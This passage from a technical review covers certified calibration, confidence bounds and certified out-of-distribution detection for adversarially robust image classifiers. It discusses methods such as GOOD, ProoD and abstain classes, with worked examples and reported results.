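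The worst ECE is harder to find because errors within a bin can cancel. In the lower bin, lowering the three correct predictions' confidence to 0.65 and raising the two wrong ones' to 0.75 gives an average confidence of 0.69. That is 0.09 above the bin's accuracy of 0.6, a smaller gap than before the attack. Raising all five to 0.75 widens the gap to 0.15. The upper bin can also reach a gap of 0.15, so the worst ECE is 0.15.

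Predictions can also move between bins. Suppose the five confidences in the lower bin can range from 0.65 to 0.85. An attacker can move the three correct predictions up to 0.8, which puts them in the upper bin, and keep the two wrong ones just below 0.8. Each bin then contains only correct or only wrong predictions, so no errors cancel and the ECE rises to almost 0.30.

Emde and colleagues therefore optimize the confidences and the bins together. For N predictions, they maximize

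(1/N) × the sum over bins m of |the sum over predictions n of a_nm (c_n − p_nm)|

Here a_nm is 1 if prediction n is in bin m and 0 otherwise, c_n is 1 if prediction n is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and p_nm is the prediction's confidence in bin m. Each prediction must be in exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both its own limits and the bin's.

This mixed-integer program is nonlinear because it multiplies a_nm by p_nm. Emde and colleagues solve it approximately with ADMM, an algorithm that alternates between simpler subproblems. They call the result an approximate certified calibration error. It can be too low if the algorithm misses the maximum, or too high if the limits on confidence are loose.

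Under the same assumptions, the ECE cannot exceed the average, over all predictions, of 1 − l for correct ones and u for wrong ones. This limit is simpler to calculate because it ignores all cancellation within bins. In the first version of the example, it is 0.33, more than twice the true worst case of 0.15.

Emde and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on 500 ImageNet images and on CIFAR-10, where they used 2,000 images with label certificates to calculate the worst ECE. They also fine-tuned networks on images altered to damage calibration instead of to change the label. The table gives the approximate worst ECE on CIFAR-10 for networks within 3 percentage points of the best certified accuracy:

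| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary adversarial training | Best result with calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90% | 9.97% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.83% | 27.07% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.30% | 41.32% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.36% | 47.08% |

At a radius of 0.5, confidence and accuracy could differ by an average of 49 percentage points, even though every label in the calculation was certified. Calibration training helped mainly at larger radii, and on ImageNet it improved results by only 1 to 2 percent.

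### Bounds for each bin

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a method for classifiers without smoothing or special training. It works on any trained classifier that is differentiable, and gives a separate bound for each confidence bin. For perturbations of Euclidean length up to R, the gap between accuracy and average confidence in a bin should be at most

the gap on unaltered data + √(ln(2/α) / (2m)) + LR

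The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the sampling error of an average over m examples. Fillioux and colleagues set α, the permitted probability of error, to 0.05. L is the highest estimate, among the bin's examples, of how fast confidence changes with the input. For example, if the original gap is 0.05, the bin has 200 examples, L is 0.5 and R is 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.20. The method excludes examples whose confidence is close enough to the edge of a bin that a perturbation might move them into another.

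The result is an estimate rather than a proof, because Fillioux and colleagues approximate the local Lipschitz constant by the gradient of the confidence at the original input, and the confidence may change faster at nearby inputs. In the earlier one-neuron network, z_1 = 0.5 and z_2 = 2 max(0, x − 0.7). At x = 0.65 the gradient is zero, so the estimated bound on the change in confidence is also zero. But at x = 0.75, which is within R = 0.1 of the original input, the confidence has fallen from 0.62 to 0.60.

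Hoeffding's inequality also doesn't limit how many predicted labels an attacker can change, so it cannot bound accuracy under attack. If every example in a bin had a label certificate, an attacker could not change the accuracy on those examples.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 medical image datasets with R = 0.1. They calculated the bounds on validation data and checked how often they held on test data. The bounds held in 90 to 99 percent of bins for the two smaller Vision Transformers on the eight datasets without a known shift between training and test data. Two simpler methods used the miscalibration measured on perturbed images as the bound, and their bounds held in fewer than half of the bins. But the new bounds were loose, differing from the actual gap by an average of 0.32 to 0.50, where the largest possible gap is 1.

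On the other three datasets, where the test data differed from the training data, the bounds held less often. For a ResNet-18, the share that held fell as low as 23 percent under some attacks. Fillioux and colleagues describe their work as an exploratory first step.

### Confidence after robust training

Several studies find that adversarial training makes networks under-confident, and Ledda and colleagues derive a reason for two classes. Suppose that the true probability of class 1 at some input is q, and that an attack can lower the network's probability for the correct class by β. Adversarial training then chooses the network's probability p for class 1 to minimize

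−q ln(p − β) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p − β)

The minimum is at p = q − β(2q − 1). Without an attack, β is zero and the network gives the true probability. With q = 0.9 and β = 0.1, it gives 0.82, so it is under-confident on unaltered inputs. The derivation treats β as fixed, which is wrong when a class's probability is already below β. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It may have a similar effect, and a loose bound may act like a stronger attack, but the derivation does not cover this case.

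Measurements by Emde and colleagues support this account. On unaltered images, their adversarially trained networks had a calibration error of 20.69 percent on CIFAR-10 and 9.03 percent on ImageNet, compared with 3.06 and 3.70 percent after ordinary training. Attacks that raised confidence in the predicted class reduced the adversarially trained networks' errors to 11.92 and 0.91 percent, which indicates that their confidence had been too low.

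On CIFAR-100, Obadinma and colleagues found that three networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, were worse calibrated than an ordinary ResNet-50 on unaltered images but much better calibrated under attack. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.137 to 0.190 on unaltered images, compared with 0.052 for the ordinary network, and 0.209 to 0.248 under the maximum miscalibration attack, compared with 0.606. A ResNet-50 that the researchers trained adversarially had lower ECEs than the ordinary network in both cases, at 0.035 on unaltered images and 0.431 under attack.

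Grabinski and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion after comparing 71 robust networks with ordinarily trained counterparts. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, they report a mean ECE of 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the others. The 0.67 cannot be an ECE of the usual kind, because ordinary networks get most CIFAR-10 images right, and a network that is right 90 percent of the time can be over-confident by at most 10 percentage points on average. Their general formula for ECE allows other ways of averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which may explain the high figure.

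Grabinski and colleagues define over-confidence as the average confidence in wrong predictions. A network with low confidence in everything does well on this measure even if it is under-confident overall. Their finding that robust networks are consistently less over-confident is therefore compatible with the under-confidence that Emde and colleagues measured. Grabinski and colleagues also note that robust networks are not always better calibrated, especially on unaltered images.

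In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), one form of adversarial training raised text classifiers' average confidence on unaltered text from 97.08 to 99.97 percent. Whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on the training method and the task, so a developer has to measure it on labelled data.

If a robustly trained network is under-confident, temperature scaling with T below 1 can raise its confidence, but any certified limits on confidence must then be recalculated.

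## Can a certified classifier still be confidently wrong?

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a horse, a verifier certifies the label, and every image in the perturbation set still shows a horse. Then the network cannot give any image in the set a wrong label, at any confidence. It could do so only if another class's logit were at least as high as the logit for "horse", and the certificate rules this out.

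If the network labels the original photograph "deer" instead, a certificate guarantees that error on the whole set, and the network may be confident in it. With ten classes, if the "deer" logit exceeds every other by at least 5 throughout the set, the network's confidence in "deer" never falls below 94 percent. The Lipschitz test accepts any input whose margins are large enough for the chosen ε, so a confident error can pass while a correct answer with a narrow lead fails. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking Certified Defenses* that an attacker can build inputs that a network mislabels and that receive their own certificates.

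A label certificate covers only the inputs in its perturbation set. Even if all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had certificates at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, their perturbation sets together would contain fewer than one in 10³⁶¹⁴ of the possible images. Most of the remaining images are noise, but some are photographs of things a CIFAR-10 network has no class for, such as chimpanzees. Any confident label the network gives these photographs is wrong.

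### What a failed proof leaves open

A counterexample refutes the label claim whether the network's confidence in the wrong class is 22 percent or 99 percent. If the verifier returns a counterexample, a user can run the network on it to find the confidence. But the verifier usually stops at the first counterexample it finds, and the network may be much more confident in a wrong label on another input in the set.

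The margin bounds contain more information than the verdict. If the margin of the correct class y over a competitor j is at least m_j throughout the set, then

p_j ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(m_j))

at every input in the set. A bound of m_j = −1 is too low to certify the label, but it limits the confidence in class j to 73 percent. To reach 99 percent, j would have to lead y by at least ln 99, or about 4.60. A verifier that reports only "unknown" discards this information.

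### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The ray crosses only finitely many of the boundaries where a ReLU changes mode, so beyond some distance every mode is fixed and each logit is a linear function of α:

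z_i = s_i α + a_i

Let k be the class with the largest slope s_k. Its margin over any other class j is (s_k − s_j)α + a_k − a_j, which grows without limit as α increases. The other classes' exponentials therefore shrink toward zero relative to k's, and the confidence in k tends to 1. Dividing the logits by a temperature slows this but does not change the limit.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights on any of the network's linear regions. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope.

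The earlier one-neuron network, with z_1 = 0.5 and z_2 = 2 max(0, x − 0.7), shows both the effect and the condition. The confidence in class 2 is 0.89 at x = 2, 0.9997 at x = 5, and about 10⁻⁸ below 1 at x = 10. When x is below 0.7, the neuron is inactive and both logits are constant, so their weights on x are both zero. The confidence in class 1 then stays at 0.62 however far x falls.

Label certificates become easier to obtain far from the data, because the margins grow while the Lipschitz constant stays the same. At x = 10, for example, the one-neuron network has a certificate for class 2 even with ε = 1. A certificate therefore does not indicate that an input resembles the training data.

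The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9 percent. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Most of the scaled images fell outside the permitted pixel range, so the researchers projected them back into it. The ordinarily trained networks still classified at least 98.7 percent of the projected images with more than 95 percent confidence.

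Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on the worst perturbations of those images that an attack could find. This reduced the share of overconfident predictions on the projected images to 3.4 percent for CIFAR-10 and to zero for digits, but only to 50.2 percent for house numbers. The training cannot remove the effect the theorem describes, because the network is still a ReLU network.

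### Certified limits on confidence

An input is out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of a network's classes or otherwise differs greatly from the training data. A common way to detect such inputs is to reject any input that the network classifies with low confidence. Outlier exposure, a popular training method, lowers the network's confidence on a large collection of unrelated images. However, an attacker can raise that confidence again with a small perturbation, so a guarantee needs an upper limit on confidence that holds for every input in the perturbation set.

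Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute this limit from logit differences. Any class could receive high confidence, so they use interval bounds to find an upper bound on z_k − z_j for every pair of classes. They convert these into a limit on the confidence in each class k, as described earlier, and take the largest. Their training method, GOOD, pushes the bounds on the differences toward zero, where every class has probability 1/K. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, their CIFAR-10 network is certified to have less than 22.7 percent confidence in every class when each colour value changes by up to 0.01.

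The usual measure of detection is the AUC, the share of pairs in which a familiar image has higher confidence than an out-of-distribution one. The guaranteed AUC replaces the confidence of each out-of-distribution image with its certified upper limit. If two familiar images have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two out-of-distribution images have limits of 0.7 and 0.5, three of the four pairs are certain to be in the right order, so the guaranteed AUC is 75 percent.

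GOOD needs fairly shallow networks, because interval bounds become looser with depth. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this by adding a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability q that an input is familiar. Their system, ProoD, combines q with the classifier's probability p_i for each class:

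final probability of class i = q p_i + (1 − q)/K

Since p_i is at most 1, the final confidence is at most 1/K + q(K − 1)/K. With ten classes, if a verifier shows that q stays below 0.2 on the perturbation set, the confidence in every class stays below 0.28. The verifier only has to bound the discriminator's single logit, so the classifier can have any architecture. The formula also preserves the order of the classes when q is positive, so the classifier's label certificates remain valid.

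ProoD also stops confidence from growing far from the data. The discriminator's last layer multiplies ReLU outputs, which are never negative, by weights that are all negative. Far along a ray, each of these outputs either stays constant or keeps growing. If at least one grows, the discriminator's logit falls without limit, q tends to zero, and the final confidence tends to 1/K. Meinke and colleagues found that at least one output grew in every case they checked.

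The table gives results for both methods, in percent except for ε:

| Trained on | Images to detect | Method | ε | Accuracy | AUC, no attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | GOOD | 0.03 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| Digits | Handwritten letters | GOOD | 0.3 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD | 0.01 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | ProoD | 0.01 | 95.0 | 98.3 | 53.3 |
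| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | ProoD | 0.01 | 77.2 | 91.5 | 19.7 |
| Animal photographs | Aircraft | ProoD | 0.01 | 97.3 | 99.8 | 67.4 |

For house numbers, the guarantee is almost as good as detection without an attack. Outlier exposure had a perfect AUC on the same task, but an attack by Bitterwolf and colleagues reduced it to 62.5 percent. For letters, the guarantee is almost worthless, although the true worst case could be much better, since their attack on GOOD lowered the AUC only to 53.8 percent.

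The choice of training images also matters. On CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the worst-case loss to only the easiest 80 percent of the out-of-distribution training images, because the full set also contained pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Applying the loss to all the images lowered the ordinary AUC against CIFAR-100 from 85.6 to 70.0 percent.

ProoD's guarantees are close to the true worst case. Meinke and colleagues found attacks that lowered the AUC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed value on every dataset, so a more precise verifier would gain little. A high AUC is not enough for deployment, because a system has to choose one threshold. Meinke and colleagues found that no method available at the time gave a useful limit on how many altered out-of-distribution images would be accepted at a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images.

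*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) presents DISTRO, a method that removes noise from the image before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, DISTRO raised the average AUC under ℓ∞ attack to 83.2 percent, from 64.2 percent for ProoD. The guaranteed ℓ∞ AUC remained at about 59.5 percent because DISTRO uses the same discriminator as ProoD for its proof.

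Franco and colleagues also report a guaranteed AUC of 89.0 percent for Euclidean perturbations, but this figure does not have the usual meaning. Let p be the highest class probability after averaging over Gaussian noise. Their limit on confidence is

p + √(2/π) Φ⁻¹(p)

This limit exceeds 1 when p is above about 0.66, so it then excludes no confidence value. For p up to 1/2, their theorem gives no limit, yet they assign those images a score of zero, which counts as very low confidence. They also replace the confidence of familiar images with the value from the same formula, and the permitted perturbation differs from image to image. The 89.0 percent is therefore not a lower bound on detection under an attack of fixed size.

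The upper limit on smoothed probabilities described earlier, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ), holds for any p. It is 0.49 when p = 0.3 and R is half the noise's standard deviation σ.

### Explicit reject classes

A network can also have an output that means "no answer", such as the abstain class that Baharlouei and colleagues use. They certify that either the true class or the abstain class outscores each wrong class. This guarantee compares only logits, so the proof doesn't need softmax. It rules out wrong labels at any confidence, but an attacker may still be able to force the network to abstain. A network that always abstains satisfies the guarantee on every input, so researchers also have to report the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

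Several abstain classes can work better than one, since different kinds of altered images may need different detectors. But a network with several abstain classes tends to assign all the altered images to a few of them, so Baharlouei and colleagues add a term to the training loss that balances the use of these classes. They report that certified accuracy, counting abstention on altered images as a success, rose by more than 5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 2 percent on digits compared with a single abstain class.

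Leino and Fredrikson build their top-k method on GloRo Nets, which have the reject output described earlier. This output has the highest logit whenever the network cannot certify its label, so any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label if the network rejects neither.

This kind of rejection detects inputs close to a decision boundary, not unfamiliar ones. In the one-neuron network, the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of x, so with ε = 0.1 the reject logit is 0.2 above the lower of the two class logits. At x = 0.9, the class logits are 0.5 and 0.4 and the reject logit is 0.6, so the network rejects the input. At x = 10, the class logits are 0.5 and 18.6 and the reject logit is 0.7, so the network predicts class 2 with almost complete confidence.

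An abstain class trained on altered images has a similar limitation. Far from the data, it can be the predicted class only in directions where its logit has the largest slope, and training near the data does not guarantee this.

### Rejecting low-confidence answers

Instead of adding a class, a system can refuse to answer whenever its confidence is below a threshold τ. This prevents errors around a correctly classified image if no wrong class reaches τ anywhere in the perturbation set. To guarantee this, a verifier has to prove an upper bound below τ on the confidence in every wrong class, as relaxed robustness requires. A failed label proof doesn't provide this bound, and neither does a single counterexample with low confidence.

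If the image has a label certificate, the threshold cannot make its label more reliable, and it may let an attacker block correct answers. With a threshold of 80 percent, the system would give no answer for the altered ship photograph described earlier, although its label is still correct. Guaranteeing an answer requires a proof that confidence in the correct class stays at or above the threshold, but the label certificate guarantees only that this confidence is at least 1/K.

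A confidence threshold does not catch high-confidence errors, which attacks often produce. Hein and colleagues measured an average confidence of almost 100 percent on altered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.9 percent on ordinary ones. The ordinary image had the higher confidence in only 3.4 percent of pairs, so a threshold would reject many correct answers before it stopped the attack. When they trained the model against confident predictions on noise, average confidence on altered images fell to 63.3 percent, but the ordinary image had the higher confidence in only 51.2 percent of pairs, about the same as guessing. These attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual budget of 8/255.

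### Should a low-confidence counterexample count as a failure?

Afzal and colleagues argue that the standard definition of robustness can be too strict. In one of their examples, a change to the horse photograph lowers the network's confidence in "horse" from 85.64 to 20.42 percent, and "deer" wins with 24.13 percent. In another, the label changes from "airplane" at 88.87 percent to "automobile" at 22.13 percent, with "airplane" at 21.42 percent. A verifier that checks only labels rejects both cases, although the wrong class leads by a logit margin of only 0.17 in the first and 0.03 in the second.

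Afzal and colleagues ask whether a network should count as non-robust if all its errors have such low confidence. Both images pass relaxed robustness at a threshold of 80 percent. Passing them is reasonable if the deployed system also gives no answer when its confidence is below 80 percent. If the system reports only the predicted label, its user receives "deer" without any warning, and the counterexample is a real failure.

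Other researchers judge a counterexample by its content. Leino and Fredrikson point out that mistaking a leopard for a jaguar is more understandable than many other errors. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new label. For example, an altered handwritten 0 may also look like a 6.

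Relaxed robustness can differ from an expert's judgment. If a network labels an ambiguous digit "6" with 99 percent confidence, an expert may accept the answer, but it counts as a failure under relaxed robustness. Labeling a clear picture of a horse "deer" with 24 percent confidence doesn't count as a failure, although an expert would call it an error, because the network's low confidence doesn't mean the image is ambiguous.

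To estimate how often counterexamples are false positives, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues replaced the expert with a group of classifiers, nine for digits and 13 for CIFAR-10. They accepted a label if about 30 percent of the group chose it. They report false-positive rates of 6.9 percent for digits and 1.95 percent for CIFAR-10. These rates match their counts for the first network and perturbation size on each dataset, but their counts across all the networks give 5.7 and 3.4 percent.

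They then checked the results for those first two networks by hand. The corrected counts give false-positive rates of 11.4 percent for digits (the paper prints 12.86) and 5.7 percent for CIFAR-10, so most counterexamples were also real errors by human judgement.

Finally, they required a counterexample to have a label that the group of classifiers had not accepted for the original image. This lowered the false-positive rate for the first digit network to 3.2 percent. But the verifier still found counterexamples for 682 images, compared with 695 under the standard definition, so allowing for ambiguous digits made the network look only slightly more robust.
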